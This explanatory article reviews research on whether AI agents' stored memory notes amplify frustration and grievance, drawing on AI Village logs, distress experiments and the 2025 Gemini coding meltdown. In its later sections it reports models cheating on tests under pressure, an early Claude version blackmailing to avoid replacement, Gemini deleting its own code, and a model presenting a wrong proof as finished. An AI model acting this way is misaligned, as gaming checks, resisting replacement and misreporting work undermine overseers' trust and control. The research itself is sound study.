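# Do AI agents' own notes amplify frustration, grievance and identity confusion?

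## Agents that keep notes, and what counts as amplification

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software gives the model a description of its situation, and the model replies with an action, such as a click, a typed command or a chat message. The software carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the model chooses its next action. Some agents have worked like this for more than a year. No model can take in a year of work at once, so these agents write notes and read them later.

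In several of the long runs, the agents' writing turned bleak or suspicious. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, published a plea for help in 2025 and a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in 2026. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent that ran a small shop wrote for a while as though it were human. The agents' notes are an obvious possible cause, because an agent that records a grievance one day reads it at the start of the next and may then write something angrier. But other explanations fit the same facts, and some of them have nothing to do with memory.

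### How an agent carries its past forward

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Apart from what it learned in training, everything the model uses must fit in that window, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the latest screenshot. Larger windows ease this limit but don't remove it, partly because a model costs more to run on more text. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) name both the limited window and the running cost as constraints on what agents can remember in *Retain or Consolidate?*.

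The scaffold is the software around the model that builds the prompt, runs the model's actions and stores its notes. Before the context window fills up, the scaffold clears it and starts again from a fresh prompt. A session is the work between two of these resets. Without notes, an agent would start every session with little more than its instructions.

The AI Village is the best-documented example. AI Digest, a charity, has run it since April 2025. Its agents are built on models from several companies. They share a chat, have a computer each, and pursue goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. The Village began with four agents and had grown to 27 by the time Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. All the agents use much the same scaffold.

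*How the AI Village works* (Adam Binksmith, 2026) lists the three parts of each prompt in order. The first is the organisers' text, which covers the agent's situation, tools and current goal. The second is the agent's memory, which is whatever the agent has chosen to write down. The third is the most recent events: chat messages from other agents, the agent's own latest actions, and the thoughts it wrote while taking them. The model therefore reads its own notes before it reads about recent events. Because the scaffold builds a new prompt after every action, a sentence in the memory is in the prompt for every decision of the session.

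After about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to consolidate its memory by writing down everything it wants to keep from its current context. The scaffold adds this entry to the end of the existing memory and starts a new session, in which the agent can no longer see the rest of the old one. The agent can put questions to a search tool, which uses another model to answer from the chat transcript, but it must first realise that something is missing. When the memory exceeds a maximum length, the agent must rewrite all of it to be shorter, though not below a set minimum. In AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), a record of a day when the agents worked on their own note-keeping, the organisers tell them that such rewrites are uncommon.

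A rewrite replaces the old memory entirely. The memory also carries over when the agent's goal changes, so a remark from a fundraising week can still be in the prompt when the agent is writing a game. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 358,414 computer actions in 10,281 computer sessions, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

Most of what agents store is dull. AI Digest makes the raw memories available, and one from May 2026, by a temporary agent called Fine-tuned Leader, consists largely of test counts, file names and credits for who wrote which module. It also describes a mistake. The agent had opened the Village's public website, which shows each agent's screen live, and mistaken its own screen for that of a colleague in trouble. When it clicked to help, its own screen changed, and more help seemed to be needed. The agent recorded this as a "critical environmental bug" and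 added a rule, in capitals, never to open that page. The rule is sensible, but the entry shows how one paragraph of stored memory can combine an event, an interpretation of it and an instruction for the future, and the next session starts with all three. Kozobarich complains that such summaries keep conclusions and lose the reasoning and doubts that came with them.

Nothing in this procedure makes gloomy notes more likely, so if an agent's notes fill up with grievance, the grievance must first come from something else. The memory of another Google model, shown in AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, opens with the agent's name, its goal, its follower count and an administrator's order to stop posting on Twitter.

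### What counts as amplification

Rumination-like amplification means a rise in negative tone or suspicion caused by the agent reading its own earlier negative text, beyond what the events alone would produce.

Amplification is how much more negative an agent's next response is when it can see its earlier negative text than when that text is hidden. To measure it, the agent and a copy each respond from the same moment, one with the text in view and the other without it. The model, the task and whatever has just happened on the screen are the same for both. The comparison is repeated often enough to average out the ordinary variation in the model's output.

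A complaint therefore doesn't have to grow from week to week to count as amplified. Suppose someone repairs a broken file system, and the agent with notes keeps protesting while the copy without notes gets on with its work. The notes explain the continued protest, even if the amount of protest stays the same. An agent's complaints can also triple over a month without any amplification, if three times as many things went wrong.

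A log on its own shows only the complaints, and at least three other processes leave the same trace.

Some models complain from the first turn. AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, a guest post from February 2026, describes two Google models in the Village that share "a profound sense of persecution". The two agents keep separate memories, which suggests that the similarity comes from the models. The evidence is weak, because the agents share a group chat and could pick up each other's phrases, and the post disclaims any rigour. But if an agent with an empty memory writes in the same tone as one with a year of notes, the notes have added nothing to the tone.

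Real failures that keep happening will also produce repeated complaints. In August 2025 the Village agents lost two days because they could not share a working link to a form, until a human found the right address. Complaints were to be expected in that case, but it can be hard to tell whether a failure was real. AI Digest's timeline of the project, which a language model summarised and which may contain errors, records a week in which agents abandoned a debating contest to document software bugs, 48% of which could not be reproduced. Many of the faults were probably the agents' own misclicks. To an agent, a click that misses a button looks much like a button that does not work, and it will look the same the next day, with or without notes. Notes could add a diagnosis, because an agent that reads "the platform is broken" before it clicks has less reason to suspect that it misclicked.

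Distress can also build up inside one context window, without any stored notes. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of emotional instability in language models, gave models unsolvable puzzles and repeatedly told them they were wrong. A judge model rated the strongest negative emotion in each reply from 0 to 10, and in the full version of the test about 80% of replies came to score 5 or more. This happened within a few turns of a single conversation. Rereading may well contribute, since the model sees its own earlier replies each time it answers, so this buildup can meet the definition above. But the text it rereads is only minutes old, and a reset would erase it. Whether stored notes amplify anything is a narrower question, which can be answered by comparing the agent's behavior with and without its notes while keeping the recent conversation in place.

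A large log is not enough to settle whether agents' notes amplify frustration, grievance or identity confusion. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* holds about 165,000 stored memories and more than a million turns of computer use, and its documentation describes two problems for researchers. Agents misreport what happened, so their accounts need to be checked against the screenshots. The organisers have also changed the prompts, tools and memory system over time, so a shift in an agent's behaviour may come from those changes. A third problem is that agents write gloomier notes after bad days, so gloomy memories and gloomy sessions would go together even if the memories had no effect.

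### The human comparison

The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema defined depressive rumination as "passively and repetitively focusing on one's symptoms of distress" and on the circumstances around them. In the standard experiment, reviewed in Watkins (2008), *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*, people spend eight minutes on either prompts about themselves and their feelings or neutral images, such as a fire darting round a log. Those who ruminate end up in a worse mood than those who distract themselves, but only if their mood was already low at the start. Anger seems to behave similarly. Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009), in *The Interaction of Mood and Rumination in Depression*, cite experiments in which people were first made angry, and rumination then increased their anger while distraction did not. Many of these studies had no group that did neither task, so part of the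 difference may come from distraction helping. In Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema's own experiment, with 83 people, mood returned to its starting level after everyone had ruminated. The comparison with agents covers only one feature, that negative content recurs and may affect what follows. A person's low mood lasts between bouts of rumination, whereas what an agent carries from one session to the next is text, which the scaffold puts into the prompt whatever the agent's last tone was. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that an external log "is not yet autobiographical memory". A researcher can also delete an agent's notes and rerun it from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

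Words such as "despair", "frustration" and "grievance" describe text and behaviour here. A grievance is a lasting claim in an agent's text that someone or something is wronging it. The evidence does not settle whether the agents feel anything, and their own statements are little help. Answering an AI Digest questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it would never have "the direct, qualia-rich experience" of love or grief, meaning what they feel like. In the Village, after a false alarm about its retirement, the same model wrote: "I had made peace with my own erasure." Training on human writing could produce either sentence. Some experimental evidence suggests that models can report on their internal states under restricted conditions, but *Functional Emotion Without Character* describes the ability as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

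### Four candidate causes

Suppose an agent in the Village misses a button several times and writes in its thoughts that the interface is sabotaging it. At the fortieth action it consolidates its memory and includes that sentence in the new entry. It then starts the next session with the sentence in its memory and the button still on the screen. If it now writes something worse, there are four possible causes, and testing each one requires a different change while the rest of the situation stays the same.

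- The model. Training may have left it prone to this kind of writing before it reads a word of its own. Putting a different model in the same situation, with the same notes, would show how much of the tone belongs to the first one.
- Events, which include the task, the tools and what people and other agents do. Here the thing to change is the situation: repair the button, or have someone answer politely, and see whether the complaints fade.
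- Recent context, meaning what has built up in the window since the last reset, and above all the agent's own latest thoughts and replies. A redaction test hides the model's earlier text and leaves the events visible.
- Stored notes, the only one of the four that carries the agent's own words past a reset. To isolate them, a researcher would start two copies of the agent in the same session, one with its memory intact and one with the grievance taken out.

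## How a written mood can feed itself, step by step

When the agent missed a button and blamed the interface, its complaint started with an event, the missed click. The agent responds to such an event, writes a note about it, reads that note at the start of the next session, and responds again. The tone can rise or fall at each step, and whether a mood builds up over weeks depends on all the steps together, so a model that complains freely may stay level if its notes are dry, and a fairly calm model can drift if its notes are vivid and it takes them seriously.

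### Once round the loop

Models can respond to a setback, such as a failed click, in different tones. In *Gemma Needs Help*, the mean frustration score of one Google model, Gemma 27B, rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns of rejected answers, while models from other companies hardly reacted. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for activity patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. A "frustrated" pattern became active when an on-screen interface did not respond as expected. But when a user criticised the model, the activity just before its reply leaned towards calm. A calm reply weakens the loop at the start because the model then has nothing bleak to write down.

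Then the agent consolidates its memory. It might write that the button needs a click slightly lower down, or that the interface is hostile, and the next session will start quite differently depending on which it wrote. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of memory systems, points out that each round of summarising drops rare details. A mood can therefore outlast the details that would have explained it, though it can also disappear if the summary keeps the facts and drops the tone.

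Sofroniew and colleagues also searched Claude for a lasting emotional state attached to the assistant character and did not find one. The patterns they found track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting state might be implicit in the computations the model stores about its context, but a reset clears those too and leaves only the notes.

Their experiments also suggest how an earlier sentence can affect a later reply. In one, a user asks for advice about an anniversary party after saying that the marriage has been "really hard" lately, or "really good". The sentence about the party is identical in both versions, yet the "happy" pattern just before the reply was much stronger after "good". In a separate set of eight prompts, emotion activity at that point correlated at 0.87 with activity during the reply. A bleak line in an agent's memory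 could work in the same way, though the party experiment tested a user's remark, not an agent's own notes. The effect would also depend on how often the line returns to the agent's context. Many scaffolds, unlike the Village's, retrieve only entries that resemble the current task, so a complaint about buttons would return mainly during tasks that involve buttons.

Notes can also change what happens next. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that some service always fails. It then stops calling the service, so it never gets the evidence that would correct it. Reading about failure may also cause failure. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) compared matched runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that keeping the text of failed actions in view lowered later success. The matching matters because hard tasks produce both more errors and fewer successes, so a correlation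 alone would prove little. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls a similar effect self-conditioning. Its hand count puts about 48% of failures in ALFWorld and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants, in roughly this category, though it warns that judging individual steps is subjective. Stored mistakes can spread to later tasks too, as *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found with a driving agent's memory.

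None of these studies measured mood, but more failures give an agent more to complain about. Experience with errors can also help an agent recover from later ones. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. Some of that gap may exist only because certain types of error are always easy to recover from.

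An agent may relearn a bad note after someone deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. A stored rule shapes the agent's actions, the scaffold records those actions, and the agent later derives the same faulty rule from the record. In the button example, someone could remove "the interface is hostile" but leave a log in which the agent avoids the button for a week. The agent might well read that log and reach the same conclusion again. Wang and colleagues report associations between old and new rules that fit this account, but they stress that amplification is not inevitable. To address the problem, they kept the records and discarded the lessons after each task. With the model Llama-4-Scout, success on unseen ALFWorld tasks was 29.3% without memory, 42.7% with stored lessons and 54.7% with lessons made fresh each time. The stored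 lessons were therefore useful on balance, even if some were wrong.

### The loop in symbols

Du writes an agent with memory as two formulas:

aₜ = πθ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The first gives the agent's action at step t, and the second gives the memory it will have at the step after.

- xₜ is the new input, such as a message or the result of a tool.
- Mₜ is the memory at that moment, and R is the reading operation, which picks out what the model will see of it.
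- gₜ stands for the current goals.
- πθ is the policy, the rule that turns all this into the action aₜ. In practice it is the language model, and θ stands for its weights.
- oₜ is the environment's feedback on the action, and rₜ is any signal of success, such as a test score.
- U is the updating operation, which adds to the memory, summarises it or deletes from it.

In the Village, R returns everything and U usually appends an entry. The formulas have no symbol for mood, so if an agent has a mood in any practical sense, it is in the words of the action aₜ and the memory Mₜ. The action helps determine what U writes, and the memory then helps determine the next action, which is why Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". Du also counts the recent conversation as memory, so M covers both recent context and stored notes, and a researcher who wants to separate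 the two has to split M.

### A toy model with numbers

The arithmetic below is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose one number describes the tone of a session and another describes the tone of the notes the agent reads when the session starts. Higher numbers mean a bleaker tone.

tone this session = c + g × tone of the notes

tone of the next notes = k × tone this session

Here c is the tone that the model and the day's events would produce with blank notes. The number g (unrelated to Du's goals) is how strongly the agent's tone follows its notes, and k is how much of the session's tone gets into the next notes. Putting one line into the other gives:

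tone next session = c + gk × tone this session

Only the product gk, the fraction of one session's tone that reaches the next, matters. An agent that writes bleak notes but is weakly influenced by them behaves like one that writes mildly bleak notes and is strongly influenced by them.

Let c be 2 and let the agent start with blank notes.

| Session | Tone if gk = 0.5 | Tone if gk = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
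| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Settles at | 4 | 10 |

The tone climbs even though the events are equally bad in every session. It stops climbing when one session's tone equals the next, which means tone = c + gk × tone, or tone = c/(1 − gk). At that level, the notes contribute everything above c, which is a fraction gk of the tone (half in the first column and four-fifths in the second). When gk is near 1, small increases in gk raise this level a lot. Raising gk from 0.8 to 0.9 would double it, from 10 to 20.

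A single shock, unlike a steady irritation, fades as long as gk is below 1. Suppose one terrible day adds 3 to the tone. The next session inherits 3 × gk, the one after inherits 3 × gk × gk, and so on. The extra falls below 0.1 after five sessions if gk is 0.5, and after sixteen if gk is 0.8. So when gk is below 1, one bad day can't explain a year of complaints. Something has to keep supplying c, such as repeated failures or the model's own habits. If gk is exactly 1, the shock never fades and ordinary events raise the tone by 2 every session. Above 1, the tone grows faster and faster.

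An agent with c = 4 whose notes have no effect would look the same in a log as one with c = 2 and gk = 0.5, because both stay at 4. Wiping the notes once would distinguish them, because the first agent would stay at 4 while the second would drop to 2 and then climb back through 3 and 3.5. Fixing whatever causes the complaints, which sets c to 0, would also work, because the first agent would recover at once while the second would pass through 2, 1 and 0.5.

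g can also be negative. A note such as "I blamed the site last time and it was my misclick" may make the next response milder than it would be with blank notes. If gk is −0.5, the tone settles at about 1.3, below the 2 that events alone would produce.

### What the toy model leaves out

The frustration score is capped at 10, so an agent with gk above 1 would rise to 10 and stay there. Its score would then look as steady as that of an agent that had settled.

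The model also assumes that new notes replace old ones, whereas most Village notes pile up. The thirtieth stored complaint surely adds less than the first. If each added its full weight, any positive gk would make the tone grow without limit. If the agent instead responds to the average tone of its whole memory, the tone settles at the same level, but far more slowly. With gk at 0.5, it takes about 80 sessions to get as close to 4 as it would in five sessions if notes were replaced. Recovery would also be slow.

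Events also change, partly because of the notes. An agent that has stopped trying a working button will fail more often, which raises c. This adds a second loop, so an agent could spiral even though the tone of its notes alone has only a modest effect.

### Do measured loops settle?

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect of a planted factual error, such as a wrong statement of a user's preference. They built 144 conversations of fifteen turns and replaced a statement in the third turn with a false one. The falsehood then entered the model's memory, the simulated user's next question, both or neither. When it entered both, Qwen2.5-7B's share of wrong replies rose by 58 percentage points on the next turn and by 4 points twelve turns later. This matches the fading shock in the toy model. The effect lasted longer through memory than through the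 conversation. Restoring a clean memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, while restoring a clean conversation removed 27.5%.

The type of memory also mattered. The error gradually dropped out when the system rewrote its memory after every turn, but stayed when the system stored each exchange as a separate entry. The second result was nearly guaranteed because the system never deleted entries, and an old entry does harm only if the agent reads it. A grievance also differs from a false fact in that each new failure can seem to confirm the grievance.

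Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how tone and other properties of a text changed as a model rewrote it and passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, fifty times. They then fitted a straight line with intercept I and slope s to predict each property of the last text from the same property of the first. The line's resting point is I/(1 − s), which is the toy model's formula with different letters, and it was stable for every combination of model, task and property. Models told to rephrase a text mostly preserved how positive or negative it was. Models told to take inspiration from it or continue it moved the tone more strongly towards a level of their own, which was more positive. If agents' notes work similarly, a strict instruction to preserve everything would carry a bleak tone forward, while a looser one would let the tone move towards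 the model's usual level. However, the six models tested are old, and no new bad news was added after the first text.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's output strays from that of a stronger reference model as a conversation goes on. The distance levelled off. They estimated the level where it settles by regressing each turn's change in distance on the current distance. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the goal lowered that estimate from 20.4 to 17.6. In the toy model's terms, a reminder reduces c or weakens gk. But the conversations were short, and in short series this kind of regression tends to find a pull towards a stable level even where none exists. The results do not show that the distance would level off for an agent with a year of notes.

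### A mood fed back on purpose

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, built the loop deliberately. After each turn of a conversation with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a program scored the mood of the text and updated a running mood, which was included in the next prompt. The mood had three components: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). The results concern valence.

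The conversation followed a fixed script of 25 turns on philosophical themes. The simulated user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Write m for the running mood and e for the latest score. The simplest rule was:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + α(eₜ − mₜ)

The constant α sets how much of the gap between mood and score closes each turn. Subaharan set it to 1, so the mood was just the latest score, with no smoothing. The other rule gave the mood a velocity v:

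vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + (1 − μ)(eₜ − mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + vₜ₊₁

The constant μ is the mood's inertia. At μ = 0.95, the mood keeps 95% of its previous velocity and responds only weakly to the latest score. A control group had no running mood and received no mood statement. Subaharan ran each condition five times and measured hysteresis, the area between the falling and recovering parts of the valence curve. A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point.

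| Condition | Hysteresis | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No mood fed back | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Mood fed back, no inertia | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Inertia 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| Inertia 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison for agents' notes because they differ only in the feedback. Under the same hostile script, average valence stayed near zero in the control group and dipped when the model received a statement of its own mood. A sentence about mood in the prompt can apparently enlarge a swing, which corresponds to a positive g. But valence recovered at about turn 14, when the user became friendly, so better events could still lift the mood.

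The rows with inertia are less informative about language models. When the score is constant and μ is 0.95, the rule makes the mood swing past its target and back with a period of about 28 turns, which is longer than the whole conversation. If the mood fails to recover within 25 turns, that is therefore largely because of the equation. Subaharan also reports almost no variation between runs, so five runs of one script add little to what one run shows.

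The control group's "failure to recover" means little, since its valence never fell far enough to need a recovery. The scores came from VADER, which rates text mainly from a list of positive and negative words, and they covered the user's lines as well as the model's. Most importantly, a program calculated the mood and put it into every prompt, whether or not the model would have mentioned it. An agent that writes its own notes can leave the mood out, explain it or argue with it, so its g and k have to be measured by testing its own words, such as by hiding them and seeing what changes.

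## What the model brings before it reads any notes

In the toy model, c is the tone when the notes are blank, and it reflects both the day's events and the AI model's own habits. Researchers can separate the two by putting several models through the same bad day. *Gemma Needs Help* tested nine models from seven families this way, all without stored notes. One model wrote as if it were breaking down in most of its longest conversations, while others rarely expressed more than mild annoyance.

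### Nine models and a user who always says no

Each conversation began with a task, and a scripted user then rejected every answer. Most of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model was told to reach 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 on the way, and was falsely assured that a solution existed. Other tasks were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a model could answer correctly and still be told it was wrong.

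| Task and type of rejection | Turns | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable puzzle, neutral rejections | 3 | 2,000 |
| Unsolvable puzzle, aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejections | 3 | 600 |
| Factual or opinion question, neutral rejections | 3 | 400 |
| Request from a real chatbot user, neutral rejections | 5 | 800 |
| Unsolvable puzzle, neutral rejections | 8 | 200 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored the responses for frustration. To count as frustrated, a response had to contain openly distressed language; making many attempts was not enough. The scoring instructions give "i am going insane" as an example of a 5 or 6. As a check, GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses. Its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.79, and 78% of them were within one point of Claude's.

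In the eight-turn conversations, over 70% of the runs by Gemma 27B, one of Google's downloadable models, scored 5 or more. For every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. The eight-turn set is the smallest of the five, but the gap isn't limited to it. On average across all the conditions, 35% of Gemma's responses scored 5 or more. The distress usually appeared after a few rejections. With the real users' requests, no model reached 5 before the third turn.

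Some of the rare high scores for the calmer models look like mistakes by the judge. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, got a 5 for an answer about font settings that contained the odd phrase "unbearable text mode". GPT-5.2 got a 5 for a calculus answer in which a radius would have to "expand violently". Such errors make calm models look more upset, so they can't explain the gap.

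Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem for the comparison. The researchers switched off the models' thinking where they could, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 may still have produced hidden reasoning, and the judge scored only the visible reply. An agent in the AI Village, by contrast, reads its own recent thoughts before each action. The 70% figure also reflects more than temperament, because Gemma could see its earlier replies as it wrote each new one, and this made a large difference in the study's redaction tests.

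The models also differed in whom they blamed. Gemma and Gemini mostly blamed themselves, and Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Claude Sonnet 4.5, pressed about a "De Monsa rule" it did not recognise, replied that the user might be testing whether it would eventually make something up. Grok 4.1, faced with the same question, suspected a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules). They were right to be suspicious, since the user was a script designed to provoke them. These replies were among the most extreme from each model, so they don't show how common such suspicion is. The frustration score would miss a grievance that was expressed calmly.

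What a model blames may also depend on the setting. In these tests Gemini 2.5 Pro called its own performance "abysmal", but in the Village it came to blame the platform. Chat assistants have learned to defer to their users, and in the tests the user was the only other party to blame.

### How post-training changes the tendency

Developers first train a base model to predict text, most of it written by people, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. To find out which stage produced Gemma's distress, the researchers compared base models with finished ones. Base models have not learned to take turns in a chat, so the researchers wrote the start of a reply and let each model continue it, a method called prefilling.

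The researchers started with 20 replies in which Gemma had scored 5 or more, half to puzzles and half to text questions. They cut off each reply at the first emotional phrase to make an opening. For the puzzle replies, they also made a second opening by cutting off the text after 20 tokens (word fragments), when the tone was still neutral. Claude then paraphrased the openings so that the other models wouldn't just imitate Gemma's style. Base and post-trained versions of Gemma, OLMo and Qwen (Alibaba's model family) each wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

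The three base models behaved similarly. On the puzzles, none averaged above 1.5. On the text questions, averages ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. OLMo had the most continuations scoring 5 or more, at 14%, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. From the neutral openings, 6% of post-trained Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

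The base models were similar and all the models continued the same openings, so the later difference most likely comes from post-training. OLMo is the clearest case, because its base model showed the most distress of the three on text questions and its finished version was calm.

The evidence that Gemma's own post-training made things worse is weaker. The 6% and 2% come from only ten openings, which the researchers chose from conversations in which post-trained Gemma became upset. Post-trained Gemma will probably become upset more often than usual when it continues those same conversations. Paraphrasing the openings removes Gemma's style but doesn't correct for this selection. The selection would not explain why post-training calmed the other two families, though. The researchers also could not test Gemini this way, because Google has not released its base models, so any claim about Gemini's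 post-training is an extrapolation from Gemma.

Base models can evidently produce distressed writing already. *The Pain Axis* (2026) used steering, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. When steered at moderate strength with a pattern associated with pain, models continued a neutral passage ending in "I feel:" with lines such as "I am a failure, a loser, a waste of space". Both base and post-trained models did this. Human writing is full of such sentences, and post-training seems to affect how readily models produce them.

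A developer could change this by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small training sets that read like ordinary post-training data but cause some unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined 64 sets correctly predicted a behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Because the search was deliberate, the results show that such accidents are possible, but not how often they happen. Whether one happened to Gemma is unknown, because the researchers who tested it had no access to Google's training data.

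### Gemini in coding tools, summer 2025

The best-known spiral outside a laboratory happened in mid-2025, when a Reddit user left Gemini working on a compiler in the code editor Cursor. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes the log the user found on returning. After its first attempt to fix a bug, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic". Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". After four more it wrote "the moment of truth", then immediately "I am defeated". It made more than 20 further attempts, calling itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man", and ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

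This spiral does not seem to have needed long-term notes. The user's account, quoted in Windows Central's *Google’s Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*, describes a single unattended run and mentions no stored memory. The model could presumably see its own recent messages and the failed test results, which count as recent context, one of the four candidate causes.

No person criticised the model during the compiler run, either. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Gemma's scores stayed level when it was stuck and the user only told it to continue, so being stuck was not enough to upset it. The failing tests in the compiler run may have affected the model the way the user's rejections affected Gemma. This matters for agents in general, because they routinely get error messages even when no one criticises them.

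Other users had similar experiences. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports from June to early August 2025. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a failure* describes a June case in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created.

On 7 August Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the behaviour "an annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson added that it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that some updates had already gone out. A looping bug explains the 86 repetitions well, since language models can get stuck on a phrase when each repetition makes the next more likely. But it doesn't explain well why the messages kept changing and grew bleaker over the twenty-odd attempts before that,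 and it doesn't explain why the repeated phrase was self-abuse. *Gemma Needs Help* later elicited similar self-reproach from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro using only repeated rejections, which suggests a tendency of the models and not only a fault in one product.

The 1% figure is hard to interpret. Most chatbot conversations are presumably short and successful, so the rate in long, failing coding sessions could be far higher. On the other hand, people choose the most spectacular logs to post, so posted logs could make the rate look higher than it is.

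### Pressure inside the model

The frustration score measures what a model writes, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under pressure. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters experiencing that emotion, then recorded its internal activity as it read the stories back. This gave them a pattern of activity for each emotion, which they could then track in other situations or strengthen by steering.

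In one experiment, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger with each failure. It peaked as Claude considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering suggested that the pattern was a cause of the cheating, since strengthening "desperate" on a set of similar tasks made Claude cheat more and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheating rose from 5% to 70%.

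In the other main test, the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time, and 72% when it was steered towards desperation. The released version rarely uses blackmail.

Weakening "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the text sometimes stayed composed and methodical. A judge scoring frustration would have noticed only the outbursts. Likewise, if an agent cheats under pressure but its prose and memory notes stay composed, the next session will inherit the shortcut without the emotion that accompanied it.

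Claude's post-training weakened patterns for intense emotions such as "exasperated" and "enthusiastic", and strengthened those for "gloomy" and "broody". Its calm replies are therefore not evidence that its internal state is cheerful.

Jhaveri and colleagues conclude from a survey of steering experiments that states arising naturally are weaker than those steering produces, so they tested Gemma 3 27B without steering. Rejecting the model's answers raised its frustration on several measures and increased its rate of looking at an answer key by 38 percentage points. They also gave retrained versions of the model exactly the same conversation histories as the original, and these versions were less frustrated and broke fewer rules. The difference must therefore lie in the model. Jhaveri and colleagues call their results preliminary.

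*From Stories to Features* (2026) tracked internal patterns in three small models working as coding agents. Each model made 32 attempts at each of two tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, and could give up at any point. A pattern related to fear rose in all three models as they kept failing. Only Gemma 2 9B also moved from disclaiming feelings towards acknowledging them. But an agent that keeps failing also reads more error messages, so a rising pattern might partly reflect the text in its context window.

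### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a version of this doubt about the Claude research. It proposes that the patterns track the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left, and look emotional because people describe such situations in emotional language. The argument draws on Anthropic's April 2026 report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model faced a proof that could not be completed. The "desperate" pattern rose during its honest attempts, dropped when it settled on a trivial workaround, and spiked when it doubted that this would work. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris finds satisfaction with a failed proof odd for an emotion, but natural if the pattern tracks the act of presenting finished work. A person who believed the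 proof was right would also be satisfied, so the episode does little to settle whether the patterns track emotions or situations.

The same report also gives evidence that negative emotion doesn't always make a model more dangerous. In tests of destructive actions, positive emotion patterns made Mythos Preview more likely to go ahead, while negative ones made it stop and reason. Peiris suggests checking the emotion patterns during episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. If they stayed flat while other patterns linked to concealment were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the worst behaviour.

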